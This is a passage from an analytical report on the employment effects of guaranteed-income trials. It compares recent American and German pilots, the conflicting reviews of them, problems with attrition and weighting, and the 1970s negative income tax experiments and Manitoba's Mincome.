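But the German payment was also much larger relative to its recipients' incomes. Someone with a net income of €1,850, the middle of the eligible range, had about 65% more income and did not have to share the money with a family. In the American trial, Vivalt and colleagues estimate that working hours fell by about 1.6% for each 10% rise in after-tax income. At that rate, the Germans would have cut their working week by about 10%, or four hours, a drop that would probably have been detectable in a trial of this size. So the German recipients seem to have responded less than the Americans would have to the same proportional rise in income.

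Differences between the participants could explain why the results differed. Most of the Germans had steady full-time work, whereas only 58% of the Americans had any job when they joined. In Texas and Illinois the main change was that fewer people had a job, and a payment can't delay the return to work of someone who is already employed. The German participants also had no live-in partners. In the American households, partners accounted for about half of the lost hours.

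Germany's welfare system may also help explain the difference. A low-paid German worker has health insurance and can claim a basic benefit after losing a job, while an American in the same position may have neither, so extra cash might change an American's options more. The smaller loss of earnings in Illinois, which has more generous benefits than Texas, fits this idea but is too uncertain to give it much support.

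How people joined could also have affected the results. The Americans answered a letter about a cash programme that might pay as little as $50. The Germans applied to a well-publicised trial of basic income, and some probably wanted it to succeed. That could have discouraged them from working less, although €1,200 a month could pay for a lot of time off, which is much to give up just to help the trial succeed.

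The two trials suggest that people in secure full-time jobs rarely leave them because of a three-year payment, while people with a looser connection to work are more likely to spend time without a job. This is still partly a guess, and testing it would require a trial with several thousand people of both kinds in the same country.

### How large is a "moderate" effect?

Vivalt and colleagues call the American reduction in work moderate, whereas Landry considers it minor. They are looking at much the same numbers, but they disagree partly because they judge the reduction's size by different standards.

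For each dollar paid out, household earnings fell by about 28 cents, leaving households about 72 cents better off. The government would also lose about 4 cents in tax on those earnings, a small amount because low earners in the United States pay little tax. A national scheme would make that tax loss bigger. If the government funded the payments with a 40% tax on earnings, the same fall in earnings would cost it about 11 cents per dollar paid out, even before the tax itself discouraged anyone from working.

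The combined data imply that about one in 15 recipients who would otherwise have had a job did not have one. The figure is one in nine in the payroll records and one in 32 in the surveys. It is fair to call the effect small based on the surveys, but not based on the payroll records, which are the better source for ordinary jobs.

Supporters can also no longer plausibly claim that $1,000 a month for three years raises employment among low-income Americans under 40 while the payments last, because the interval for the combined estimate, −7.4 to −0.8 points, excludes any rise. Smaller payments, or payments to people held back by one particular expense, could still have a different effect.

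## Why summaries of the American pilots reach opposite conclusions

Two summaries from 2026 cover many of the same American pilots but disagree about their effect on employment. In February, Corinth and Mayhew reported that the average effect was close to zero across 30 randomised trials but negative in the four largest. In September, the Economic Security Project reported that cash "strengthens—not undermines—employment". The summaries differ in which pilots they include, which kinds of work they consider and how they count the results.

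### How each group chose and counted its pilots

Corinth and Mayhew started from 181 programmes in a database kept by the Stanford Basic Income Lab. They removed the old negative income tax experiments, anything else that began before 2017, and permanent payments such as Alaska's oil dividend, and they added a trial in Rochester, New York. That left 122 pilots. Only 52 had a published report on what happened to the participants, 35 of those chose recipients by lottery, and 30 of the 35 reported employment. Corinth and Mayhew recorded each of the 30 trials' effect on the share of people with any paid work, then took a simple average, in which a trial with 100 recipients counts as much as one with 3,202.

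The Economic Security Project reviewed more than 40 pilots, drawing on randomised trials, studies with other kinds of comparison, and participants' own accounts. Its main claim is that full-time work rose "substantially" in nearly 60% of the programmes with relevant findings. It does not define "substantially" or say how many programmes had relevant findings. A chart compares recipients with controls in nine pilots, but most examples in the text are before-and-after changes among recipients.

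In Seattle, for instance, employment among recipients rose from 37% to 66% during the pilot, and in Saint Paul from 49% to 63%. Neither city is among Corinth and Mayhew's 30 randomised trials. In Santa Fe, full-time work rose by 19 points among parents who were enrolled at a community college when the pilot began. Many students take full-time jobs when they finish a course, so some of that rise would have happened without the cash.

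Counting successes can also mislead, because if a payment did nothing, recipients would still do better than controls in roughly half of the trials by chance. By our count, employment rose in 13 of Corinth and Mayhew's 30 trials, fell in 15 and did not change in two. It rose by at least 5 points in nine and fell by at least 5 points in six.

The two summaries can give different results even for the same city. The Economic Security Project says full-time work among recipients in Ithaca, New York, rose by 10 points in a year, while Corinth and Mayhew list an effect of zero there. Both can be right, because part-time workers may have moved into full-time jobs, and employment may have risen in the control group too. Omissions matter more than these differences. The Economic Security Project reports that single parents in the large Texas and Illinois trial were 18% less likely to hold two jobs,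 but leaves out the trial's finding that employment fell.

### What the average hides

Corinth and Mayhew's mean effect is a rise of 0.8 percentage points, and the median is a fall of 0.5. In the four trials with at least 500 recipients, the mean is a fall of 3.2 points. The other 26 trials must therefore average

(30 × 0.8 + 4 × 3.2) / 26 ≈ +1.4 points.

The four large trials had 55% of all recipients. If we weight the two groups of trials by their recipients, the average becomes

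0.55 × (−3.2) + 0.45 × 1.4 ≈ −1.1 points.

So the average can be a rise or a fall, depending on whether each trial or each recipient counts equally. The −1.1 is only an illustration, because it still gives every trial within a group equal weight. The table shows the results of other choices, using the effects and group sizes that Corinth and Mayhew list.

| How the trials are combined | Average effect on employment (points) |
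|---|---|
| Each trial counts equally | +0.8 |
| Each trial counts equally, without Denver | +0.1 |
| Each trial counts equally, without Montgomery County, Maryland | +1.4 |
| Only the four largest trials, counted equally | −3.2 |
| Each recipient counts equally | −0.4 |
| Each recipient counts equally, without Los Angeles | +1.1 |

Counting each recipient equally gives −0.4 rather than −1.1 because some medium-sized trials, in Denver, Rochester and Oakland, recorded gains of 10 to 20 points. Denver's 20-point gain alone accounts for most of the positive average. That trial enrolled homeless people and lost nearly half of them by the ten-month survey, according to University of Chicago Urban Labs' *Cash Rules Everything Around Me* (2025).

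Researchers who pool trials usually give the most weight to the most precise ones. Corinth and Mayhew did not, because they think the pilots differ too much in participants and methods to combine credibly. Their simple average is less certain than it looks. The 30 effects have a standard deviation of 8.4 points, so the standard error of the mean is 8.4/√30, or about 1.5 points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly −2 to +4.

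Most of the variation between cities could be noise, rather than evidence that cash helps people into work in some cities and draws them out of it in others. The individual results range from a fall of 19 points in Montgomery County to a rise of 20 in Denver, but the median trial had about 150 recipients and 175 controls, and lost more than a third of its participants. Even if the payment had exactly the same effect everywhere, chance would scatter the results of such trials with a standard deviation of about 7 points.

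Corinth and Mayhew found that employment effects were somewhat more negative where participants had higher incomes or were more often married. The effects did not become more negative as the payment grew relative to household income, which doesn't fit the theory that people work less because they are richer. But the results are so noisy that a real pattern would be hard to detect.

### How missing answers can create an effect

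Any average also reflects the errors in the underlying trials. Attrition averaged 37% in the 26 trials for which Corinth and Mayhew could calculate it, and almost all the pilots relied entirely on surveys.

In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 recipients and 1,000 controls, 60% of each group have a job at the end, so the payment has made no difference to employment. Among the recipients, 700 answer the final survey, and 420 of them (60%) work. Among the controls, only 500 answer, and 275 of them (55%) work. The survey shows a false 5-point gain because 325 of the 500 controls who did not answer (65%) had jobs.

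The error can also go the other way. If controls without jobs had been more likely to drop out, 325 of the 500 who answered might have been working. The payment would then seem to have reduced employment by 5 points, even though it had no effect. Even with ten times as many people in each group, the false gain would still be 5 points, and the narrower confidence interval would make it look more convincing.

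People who don't answer surveys can differ from those who do in ways that affect a trial's results. In a trial in Chelsea, Massachusetts, researchers could check health care use against official records. Landry reports that emergency room visits fell by 27% among recipients, and that the fall was concentrated among people who had not answered the surveys, so researchers with only survey data would have missed most of it.

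### The trials that carry the weight

The average for large pilots comes from the Texas and Illinois trial and three others with more than 500 recipients each. The table also includes two smaller trials that reviewers often cite.

| Trial | Monthly payment | Length | Recipients | Controls | Effect on employment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG:LEAP, Los Angeles | $1,000 | 12 months | 3,202 | 4,992 | −4 |
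| Chelsea Eats, Massachusetts | $200 to $400 | 9 months | 1,067 | 730 | +0.2 |
| Compton Pledge, California | $300 to $720 | 2 years | 695 | 1,402 | −5 |
| Baby's First Years, four urban areas | $333 | over 4 years | 400 | 600 | −1 |
| Minneapolis | $500 | 2 years | 200 | 329 | +8 |

The BIG:LEAP pilot in Los Angeles had more than half of the recipients in the four largest trials. It was open to parents and pregnant women below the federal poverty line, and the average household income was about $14,500. But 55% of the original sample dropped out. In *The American Guaranteed Income Studies*, Kim, Castro and colleagues (2024) filled the gaps by multiple imputation, which predicts each missing answer several times from the available answers. This works if the people who stopped answering resemble those with similar recorded characteristics who carried on, but it cannot detect unreported new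 jobs.

Kim and colleagues announced that recipients were significantly more likely than controls to find full-time work "than to remain unemployed not looking for work". Corinth and Mayhew list the same trial as a 4-point fall in employment. These invented figures show how both statements could be true:

| Per 100 people | Controls | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Working full time | 25 | 25 |
| Working part time | 25 | 21 |
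| Out of work and looking | 30 | 42 |
| Out of work and not looking | 20 | 12 |

The controls include 1.25 full-time workers for each person not looking for a job, compared with about 2.1 among the recipients. Recipients are therefore more likely to work full time than to have given up looking, although no more recipients than controls have full-time jobs and four fewer have any job.

In Compton, about 346 of the 695 households that received money answered the survey after 18 months. The 5-point fall in employment was not statistically significant, and average weekly hours hardly changed. University of Chicago Urban Labs highlights a 13-point fall in employment among people who had been working part time at the start, with no change among full-time workers. Landry points instead to single mothers, whose hours rose by 30%, so an accurate summary could emphasize either a fall or a rise in work.

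The income figures from Compton are harder to believe. Recipients' household income, excluding the payments, was $333 a month lower than the control group's. The payments averaged $400 to $500 a month, so households would have lost roughly 70 cents of other income for each dollar received, compared with 28 cents in Texas and Illinois. It is hard to see how households could lose so much if hours stayed the same, so chance or misreporting probably explains part of the difference.

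The Chelsea Eats program paid small amounts from September 2020 to May 2021 to help people through the pandemic, and researchers measured employment after six months. About 1,026 recipients responded to the survey. If about half of the participants had jobs, the 95% confidence interval would extend nearly 5 percentage points either side of the tiny estimated gain in employment, so the result is compatible with the 4-point fall in Texas and Illinois. It is also weak evidence about the effect of longer payments, because the fall in Texas and Illinois took more than a year to reach its full size.

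**Baby's First Years** enrolled mothers of newborns in and around New York, New Orleans, Omaha and Minneapolis. About 380 of the 400 recipients answered, so attrition is much less of a worry than in Los Angeles or Compton. The measured effect was a 1-point fall, but by the same rough calculation the true effect could easily be a fall of 7 points or a rise of 5. Mothers of babies may also respond differently from other adults, since many would be at home for a time anyway.

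The 8-point gain in Minneapolis comes from exploratory results. The main paper by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported only an index that combined whether people worked and how much, so Corinth and Mayhew took the employment figure from the economists' other tables. Even if every participant had answered, the interval would run from about −1 to +17 points.

### Two headlines from Alameda

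Alameda, a city on San Francisco Bay, paid 150 low-income residents $1,000 a month for two years, starting in December 2023. A lottery had picked 192 people, but 42 could not be reached, turned out to be ineligible or declined. The evaluators compared the programme group with 180 controls and treated the 42 as people who had not answered the survey.

The City of Alameda's *Rise Up Alameda Guaranteed Income Study* (2026) found that recipients were less likely than controls to work full time after one year and after two, and more likely to work part time after two. The city concludes that participants "pursued more flexible working arrangements" without a detectable fall in hours. A critic could use the same result to say that guaranteed income pushes people out of full-time jobs. The two descriptions differ only in whether recipients wanted part-time work or settled for it, and the survey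 results on hours and jobs cannot show which is true. The shift was concentrated among people who already had a job when they applied, which suggests that some of them chose shorter hours.

In Alameda, recipients worked 1.4 fewer hours a week than controls after one year and 2.4 fewer after two. The second figure is nearly twice the fall in Texas and Illinois, where the trial was large enough to show that chance was an unlikely explanation. But if weekly hours in Alameda had a standard deviation of 20, the confidence interval for the two-year estimate would run from about −7 to +2 hours, even if every participant had responded.

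Household income gives another reason for doubt. With the payments included, recipients' households had $8,221 a year more than controls after one year and $3,602 more after two. The payments came to $12,000 a year, so without them recipients' households would have had about $3,800 less than controls in the first year and $8,400 less in the second. The city attributes the smaller gap in the second year to rising incomes in the control group, but if the groups were comparable, recipients' incomes would have risen as much if they had not received the cash.

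Some of the shortfall may come from lost benefits, because recipients were also less likely to receive food stamps or disability payments. The income figures may also be unreliable. Recipients reported an average household income of $31,836 when they applied and only $32,353 a year later, after receiving $12,000 in payments.

Accounts of the first-year results had already conflicted. Corinth and Mayhew list a 7-point fall in employment. The Alameda Post's *Alameda’s Guaranteed Income Recipients See Improvements in Finances and Beyond* reported "no negative effect on employment". A trial this small could easily show a 7-point fall by chance or fail to detect a real one.

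### Unpaid care and full-time jobs

Alameda's evaluation, like the final Stockton paper, counted unpaid work when it compared how many people in each group were working. If a recipient gives up a supermarket job to look after her father, that counts as a fall in employment by Corinth and Mayhew's definition but not by Alameda's. Either measure can be useful, but an average that mixes them has no clear meaning.

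Corinth and Mayhew could not remove the problem completely, because the report on a trial in Baltimore did not separate unpaid household work from paid jobs. Some of the 7-point gain they report there may therefore come from carers. They point out that earnings made up a larger share of income for recipients than for controls, which suggests that paid work may have risen too. Their 7-point gain for Stockton is in full-time work, not in the share of people with any job.

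Full-time work can rise while employment falls. If five part-time workers in a group of 100 go full time and five other part-time workers leave their only jobs, full-time work rises by 5 percentage points and employment falls by 5. The Economic Security Project would report the rise in full-time work, while Corinth and Mayhew would report the fall in employment.

Corinth and Mayhew list a 10-percentage-point fall in employment in Shreveport, Louisiana. The Economic Security Project says participants there reported cutting second jobs or overtime to spend time with their children. They may well have done so, but people who cut back in these ways still have a job, so this can't explain a fall in the share of people employed. The fall might be due to chance, because the study was small, with 110 recipients and 132 controls.

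### Pandemic aid

All 30 trials ran at least partly during the pandemic or soon after it. Unemployment rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to 14.8% in April, then fell quickly. The recovery inflates before-and-after employment figures but does not bias a comparison between recipients and controls.

Pilots that ran during the pandemic may not show what the same payment would do in normal times. From July to December 2021, the federal government paid most parents $300 a month for each child under six and $250 for each older child. A mother of two, aged four and eight, would have received $550 a month with no work requirement. In a pilot that paid $500 a month, parents in the control group were therefore getting a similar guaranteed income for half a year. The trial still measured the effect of an extra $500, but a second $500 may change a family's decisions less than the first. People also received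 stimulus cheques and, if they were unemployed, weekly supplements of $300 to $600.

On the other hand, closed schools and fear of infection may have made some people more inclined to stay at home if they could afford it. Corinth and Mayhew cite a study by Lippold and Łuczywek, who used tax records to compare parents whose children were just under six with parents whose children were just over. The families with younger children got slightly more money, and the parents worked less. Relative to the income gained, the reduction in work was at least twice as large as in the four large pilots. Other studies of the same child payments found no significant change in work, but most of them compared periods before and after the policy began, when many other things were changing.

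Corinth and Mayhew plotted each pilot's effect against its dates and saw no clear trend. This is mild evidence against a large distortion, but it doesn't rule one out, because the last of the 30 pilots began only seven months after the official end of the emergency, when prices had risen sharply.

### What the quality reviews add

Landry dealt with weak trials by leaving them out. He limited his review to trials that met his standards for sample size, planning and response rates, and that had evidence that the lottery had produced similar groups. He also excluded pilots for narrow groups such as homeless people. The four that remained were Compton, Chelsea, Baby's First Years and the trial in Texas and Illinois. He did not include the Los Angeles trial, which had the largest sample.

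Landry weighted the four trials by their precision and estimated that employment fell by 1.26 percentage points. When he wrote in December 2024, the researchers in Texas and Illinois were reporting a 2-point fall, but they now report a 4.1-point fall. We can estimate the effect of this update by weighting each trial by the number of recipients who answered. The average fall increases from 1.4 points, which is close to Landry's estimate, to 2.2 points.

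*Effects of Recent Guaranteed Income Pilots in the United States* (Peng, Hahm and colleagues, 2025), a broader review from Indiana University, scored 26 papers on a 13-point checklist and found mixed effects on work. Only five of the papers had been peer reviewed. The review classed 17 as randomised trials, although three of those had no true control group. Some of the papers also cover the same programme. Four describe the trial in Texas and Illinois, and at least seven study the temporary expansion of the federal child tax credit.

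The checklist awards points for criteria such as a paid control group, a registered analysis plan and a correction for testing many outcomes. These criteria are sensible, but none concerns attrition, so a trial that lost more than half of its participants, as the one in Los Angeles did, would lose no points for it. Peng and colleagues also report that peer-reviewed papers scored higher for transparency, by 2.6 points to 1.9, but peer review earns a point in that category, which is more than the 0.7-point difference.

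A larger problem is that Peng and colleagues recorded the direction of each effect largely as the original evaluators described it. Five of the trials they marked as positive for work also appear in Corinth and Mayhew's list: Cambridge, Columbia, Los Angeles, Paterson and Ulster County. Corinth and Mayhew found a gain only in Cambridge, and list falls of 2 points in Columbia, 3 in Paterson, 4 in Los Angeles and 12 in Ulster County.

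Different definitions of improvement explain some of the disagreement. Peng and colleagues counted moves into caregiving as improvements in Paterson. But a review that repeats evaluators' favourable descriptions will also tend to be favourable, however carefully the reviewers score the methods. Landry avoided this problem by recording a numerical result for each trial, as did Corinth and Mayhew.

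### Which pooled claims survive

The Economic Security Project's claim that full-time work rose in most programmes does not show that the cash caused the rise, because too much of it relies on before-and-after figures from a period when employment was rising anyway. The examples do show that recipients in many cities were working more at the end than at the start, contrary to predictions that they would leave work in large numbers.

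Corinth and Mayhew's 0.8-point average gain is calculated correctly, but it is weak evidence that cash raises employment. The gain nearly disappears without Denver, and its interval includes a fall of 2 points. Their 3.2-point fall in the large trials is more informative, but less certain than it sounds. If we treat the four results as a sample from all the large trials that might have been run, the interval runs from a fall of about 7 points to a slight gain. The trial with the most recipients also has some of the worst attrition.

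When we replace Los Angeles with Baby's First Years, which kept nearly all its recipients, the simple average is still a fall in employment of 2.5 points. The same fall of about 2 points would fit within the likely range of error for all five of these trials, including Chelsea, where employment did not seem to change.

The large pilots' results are broadly consistent with earlier research. Economists often express the effect of income on employment as an income elasticity, the percentage change in employment divided by the percentage change in income that caused it. In Texas and Illinois, employment fell by 7% of its starting level and income rose by 40%, which gives an elasticity of −0.18. The four large trials also average −0.18. A review for the Congressional Budget Office put the usual range between 0 and −0.1, so the large pilots suggest a slightly stronger response than economists had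 expected.

Landry therefore disagrees with Corinth and Mayhew less than it appears. Landry describes the impact on work as minimal, while Corinth and Mayhew stress that the larger trials show a fall. Both sets of results suggest that payments like these put between one and three recipients in 100 out of work while the payments last, with a real possibility that the true figure is slightly outside that range.

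Unpublished results could change the overall findings. When Corinth and Mayhew wrote, 70 of the 122 pilots had not published a report. Some were still running, but if organisers are slower to publish disappointing findings, the available trials make cash look better for employment than it is. There is too little evidence on full-time work to support any average. The Economic Security Project's chart covers only nine pilots, and the results from Stockton and Alameda were opposite.

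## The negative income tax experiments of the 1970s

Corinth and Mayhew left the oldest American trials out of their average. These trials were larger and longer than most recent pilots, and researchers could check some of the results against official records.

In 1965 the Office of Economic Opportunity, the agency running President Johnson's war on poverty, proposed a national guaranteed income costing $4.7 billion. Opponents feared that able-bodied people would stop working, and there was little data to test this because existing welfare programmes excluded most working men. *Economic Response to a Guaranteed Annual Income* (Hum and Simpson, 1993) credits the idea of an experiment to Heather Ross, a graduate student in economics, and says that officials called the first trial a "work-incentive experiment" for political reasons.

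The four American trials had cost about $110 million by September 1980, according to *Income Maintenance Experiments* (1981), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Only 28% of that went to families, and the rest paid for administration and research. Burtless describes the American plans in *The Work Response*, and Hum and Simpson describe Mincome, a similar trial in the Canadian province of Manitoba.

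| Trial | Families | Who took part | Guarantee | Withdrawal rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania, 1968–72 | 1,357 | Couples in declining urban areas | 50–125% of the poverty line | 30–70% | 3 years |
| Rural Iowa and North Carolina, 1969–73 | 809 | 85% couples, 15% single mothers | 50–100% | 30–70% | 3 years |
| Gary, Indiana, 1971–74 | 1,780 | Black families, 59% headed by single mothers | 77% or 101% | 40% or 60% | 3 years |
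| Seattle and Denver, 1970–82 | 4,800 | 61% couples, 39% single mothers | 92–135% | 50% or 70%, or falling from 70% or 80% as income rose | 3, 5 or 20 years |
| Mincome, 1974–79 | 1,187 in Winnipeg, plus the town of Dauphin | Low-income households | C$3,800–5,800 a year | 35–75% | 3 years |

### One family's payments

In Seattle and Denver, the guarantee for a couple with two children was $3,800, $4,800 or $5,600 a year. *Do income maintenance programs break up marriages?* (Cain and Wissoker, 1987) gives the median American family income in 1971 as $10,300. The table shows what such a couple would receive with the lowest guarantee and a 70% withdrawal rate, and with the highest guarantee and a 50% rate.

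| Family earnings | Payment ($3,800, 70%) | Total income | Payment ($5,600, 50%) | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $3,800 | $3,800 | $5,600 | $5,600 |
| $2,000 | $2,400 | $4,400 | $4,600 | $6,600 |
| $4,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $3,600 | $7,600 |
| $6,000 | $0 | $6,000 | $2,600 | $8,600 |

The smaller payment ends when the family earns $5,429 (3,800/0.7), and the larger one ends at $11,200 (5,600/0.5). The highest such break-even point in the trial was $12,000, so some families with above-average incomes could still receive money.

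If the father earns $4,000 and the family is on the less generous plan, the family receives $1,000 but would keep only $30 of his next $100, so the income and substitution effects both discourage work. A flat $1,000 payment would have only the income effect, so these trials cannot show directly how people would respond to it.

The comparison is less simple for single mothers, because those in the control group could claim Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), the main welfare programme. AFDC officially reduced benefits by 67 cents for each dollar earned, so a negative income tax with a 50% rate should have made work more rewarding, but Burtless notes that AFDC's effective rate was as low as 30% in the mid-1970s. Moffitt (1981) therefore warned in *The negative income tax* that there might be little basis for the common claim that a negative income tax encourages work more than welfare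 does.

Because families faced different guarantees and withdrawal rates, economists could estimate the effect of extra income separately from the effect of a lower reward for work, though this takes more assumptions than comparing recipients with controls. Burtless's averages imply that, when the reward for work stayed the same, husbands earned 8 to 11 cents less for each extra dollar of income and single mothers about 17 cents less. These estimates are fairly close to the 16 cents in the recent trial in Texas and Illinois, which is comparable because its flat payment also left the reward for work unchanged.

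### How much less people worked

The next table gives the change in hours worked per year, with the percentage change in brackets. The results for each American trial come from Burtless. The Winnipeg results come from Hum and Simpson, who also quote the averages that Robins published in 1985 under the title *A Comparison of the Labor Supply Findings from the Four Negative Income Tax Experiments*.

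| | Husbands | Wives | Single mothers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania | −21 (−1%) | −56 (−25%) | |
| Iowa and North Carolina | −56 (−3%) | −178 (−28%) | |
| Gary | −114 (−7%) | +14 (+5%) | −112 (−30%) |
| Seattle and Denver | −164 (−9%) | −128 (−18%) | −144 (−14%) |
| American average (Burtless) | −119 (−7%) | −93 (−17%) | −133 (−17%) |
| American average (Robins) | −89 (−5%) | −117 (−21%) | −123 (−13%) |
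| Winnipeg | −17 (−1%, all men) | −15 (−3%) | −79 (−7%) |

The percentage reductions for wives look large mainly because few wives had paid work, so their average hours were low. GAO puts that average at 12.5 hours a week, which makes a two-hour cut a 16 percent reduction. In Burtless's average, wives gave up fewer hours than husbands did.

Nearly all the Seattle and Denver estimates were statistically significant, while those from the other trials often were not. Seattle and Denver had more families, which would be expected to make the estimates more precise, and more generous plans, which would be expected to produce a larger response.

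Robins puts the reductions at about two weeks of full-time work per year for husbands, three for wives and single mothers, and four for young people. Some of the young people were probably studying instead. Rizvi and colleagues found that in four of five studies, more teenagers in families with a guaranteed income stayed at school past the compulsory age.

Burtless reports that most of the reduction in work in Gary, Seattle and Denver came from people spending longer without a job. As in Texas and Illinois, few people shortened their working week.

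The loss of earnings was large compared with the payments. Couples in Seattle and Denver received about $2,700 a year more in benefits than the control group, in 1985 dollars, but earned almost $1,800 less. Their incomes therefore rose by only $900, and Burtless asks whether taxpayers would spend $3 to make a poor couple $1 better off. In Texas and Illinois, households ended up about 72 cents better off for each dollar paid out.

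### Earnings that recipients did not report

Part of the apparent fall in work came from recipients under-reporting their earnings. With a withdrawal rate of 50%, a recipient who hid $1,000 of earnings received $500 more than the rules allowed, while people in the control group gained nothing by hiding theirs.

Researchers checked the Gary and Seattle-Denver results against the earnings that employers reported to the unemployment insurance system. In Gary, these records showed no fall in earnings and a much smaller fall in employment. In Seattle and Denver, they broadly confirmed the results for husbands and single mothers but showed almost no fall in wives' earnings.

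This changes Burtless's $3-for-$1 calculation. Wives accounted for about $710 of the $1,800 in lost earnings. If they earned that money but did not report it, couples' incomes rose by about $1,600 rather than $900. Burtless points out that the programme cost taxpayers the same either way.

In Texas and Illinois the discrepancy was reversed, and payroll records showed a larger fall in employment than the surveys did. People who receive a flat payment have no financial reason to hide a job, because the payment doesn't depend on their earnings.

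### Dropout and unequal assignment

Many families left the experiments early. In New Jersey and Pennsylvania, analysts used data from only 693 of the 1,357 families, according to GAO. Of the rest, 269 had dropped out, and the analysts excluded 254 that had split up and 141 that had joined after the trial began. The Gary sample shrank by nearly half, and 36% of the Winnipeg families missed at least one survey.

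Dropout probably exaggerated the fall in work. Families who earned more than the break-even amount received nothing and had little reason to keep answering questions, while those who stopped working received the largest payments. The families who stayed would therefore include too many that had cut back on work. The evidence on the size of this bias conflicts. Hum and Simpson cite one study of Seattle and Denver that used social security records and found no serious problem. But Ashenfelter and Plant concluded in *Non-Parametric Estimates of the Labor Supply Effects of Negative Income Tax Programs* (1990) that the pattern of missing survey answers left their results ambiguous.

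The lotteries also gave families unequal chances of each plan. To stretch the budget, the designers placed more of the poorest families on the least generous plans and more of the better-off families on the most generous ones. The better-off families had usually worked more before the experiment, so a raw comparison with the control group would understate how much the generous plans reduced work and overstate the effect of the others. Comparing families with similar starting incomes corrects most of this. GAO cites research suggesting that a simple lottery would have changed the results for individual plans in Seattle and Denver but would not have changed the overall result much.

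The New Jersey and rural trials admitted only families with incomes below 150% of the poverty line. In a national programme, couples earning slightly too much to receive a payment might cut their hours to qualify, but the trials included almost no such couples. Leaving them out probably made the fall in work look smaller than it would be nationally.

### How the public heard the results

Researchers had expected some fall in work and were pleased that it was small. According to *A Retrospective on the Negative Income Tax Experiments* (2024), many newspapers treated any fall as enough to discredit the negative income tax.

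In 1970, while Congress was debating President Nixon's plan for a guaranteed family income, the Office of Economic Opportunity released early results from New Jersey that later findings contradicted. The criticism that followed, which GAO describes, may have made officials more cautious about the next preliminary findings, which concerned marriage.

Supporters had hoped that a negative income tax would keep families together, because AFDC went mainly to single parents. But the sociologists Groeneveld, Hannan and Tuma found that couples in Seattle and Denver who received the payments broke up more often than those who did not. In their final report, they estimated the increase at 40% to 60% for white and black couples. Opponents used the finding against President Carter's welfare plan in 1978. The researchers had first reported the finding in June 1976, but the health department did not mention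 it in testimony to Congress until February 1978. GAO blamed poor management for the delay and found no evidence of deliberate concealment.

Oddly, on the five-year plans, the lowest guarantee raised the break-up rate by 82% among white couples and 60% among black couples, while the highest raised it by only 14% and 20%. Yet a wife on the lowest guarantee would have received no more after a separation than AFDC already offered her, and the couple gained money by staying together.

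Cain and Wissoker reanalysed the data and disputed the conclusion. Many of the couples had also been offered subsidised training and job counselling, which could affect a marriage in other ways, such as by making a wife less dependent on her husband's wages. Among couples offered only cash, the break-up rate was 14% higher than in the control group, or about 57 separations a year per 1,000 couples compared with 50. The difference was not statistically significant.

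Cain and Wissoker then adjusted for dropout. A wife who left her husband usually received a larger payment, which gave her a reason to stay in the trial, while separated couples in the control group often dropped out. The adjustment reduced the estimated increase in separations to about 5%, but it depends on guesses about the couples who dropped out. They also found signs that some recipients separated earlier than they otherwise would have, while the payments lasted, and that fewer separated later.

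Their reanalysis undermines the claim that cash broke up marriages on a large scale, but it cannot show that cash had no effect. Only 518 couples received cash without the offer of training, and 606 were in the control group. If about a fifth of control couples separated within three years, the 95% interval around the 14% increase runs from a fall of about 10% to a rise of nearly 40%. The other three American trials found no clear effect on marriage, but they were poorly suited to detecting one. The original researchers defended their findings, and the two sides were still arguing in 1990.

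### Mincome: a city sample and a whole town

Canada's trial had two parts. In Winnipeg, researchers assigned scattered low-income families to different plans or to a control group. In Dauphin, a small rural town, they offered the same plan to everyone. Widerquist describes the Dauphin part as the only whole-community trial of a guaranteed income in a richer country at the time he wrote. Political interest had faded by the time the researchers finished collecting data, and the government closed the project before anyone had fully analysed the results.

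Hum and Simpson later analysed the Winnipeg data and found only small reductions in work, none of them statistically significant. Men worked less as the trial went on, but so did men in the control group. The estimate for single mothers is particularly uncertain. Hum and Simpson found a fall of 44 hours a year when they used all the survey years and 115 when they used only two of them. The table shows the average, 79.

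Participating families in Winnipeg lived among neighbours who received nothing and worked as usual. If everyone in a town can afford to work less, doing so may become more acceptable. Calnitsky and Latner (2017), in *Basic Income in a Small Town*, estimated that labour market participation in Dauphin fell by about 11 percentage points. They attributed roughly 30% of the fall to such influence between neighbours.

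That is a much larger response than in Winnipeg, but the evidence is weaker because Dauphin's residents were not randomly assigned to the program. The researchers had to compare them with people elsewhere, who may have faced a different job market. *The Town with No Poverty* (2011), by the economist Evelyn Forget, had the same limitation. It used health records to compare Dauphin residents with similar people in the rest of Manitoba. Hospital admissions fell by 8.5% relative to the comparison group, and more pupils stayed on for the final year of high school.

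### Three years of payments or five

A short trial of a negative income tax can misstate a permanent scheme's effect on work in two opposite ways. People may hesitate to leave a job when they know the payments will stop, and three years of payments make them less rich than a lifetime of payments would. Both lead the trial to understate the effect. But what Burtless calls "a sale on leisure" leads the trial to overstate it: the payment rises as earnings fall, replacing much of the lost pay, so time off is unusually cheap while the trial lasts.

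In Seattle and Denver, some families knew from the start that their payments would last five years instead of three. Burtless reports these falls in hours:

| | Three-year plans, second year | Five-year plans, largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| Husbands | −7% | −13% |
| Wives | −14% | −27% |
| Single mothers | −13% | −32% |

The table exaggerates the effect of promising payments for longer, because the largest reductions in work on the five-year plans came in the third year or later, when people had had more time to adjust. Single mothers, for example, took about four and a half years to make 90% of their eventual reduction. But at the same point in the trial, husbands and wives on the five-year plans had also cut back substantially more than those on the three-year plans, though single mothers had not.

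The five-year control group may have added to the difference. Cain and Wissoker note that researchers chose it several months into the trial, after the least settled families had dropped out. If those who remained also had steadier jobs, comparing five-year recipients only with them would overstate the fall in work.

Burtless concludes that three-year trials probably understate the response to a permanent scheme with a generous guarantee and a withdrawal rate of 50% or less. With a small guarantee and a high withdrawal rate, a trial could instead overstate the response, because people may take more time off while doing so temporarily loses them less income. A flat payment doesn't create this incentive, since people still lose the full wage for each hour they take off, so the main risk is that a short trial understates its effect.

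The Seattle and Denver payments may also have affected work long after they stopped. Price and Song (2017), in *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance*, used social security records to follow the participants for four decades. Adults who had received the payments later earned about $1,800 a year less, on average, than those in the control group. In Finland and in Texas and Illinois, the differences in employment shrank or disappeared soon after the payments ended. However, nobody has yet been able to follow those recipients for as long.

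## Whether short trials predict a permanent payment to everyone

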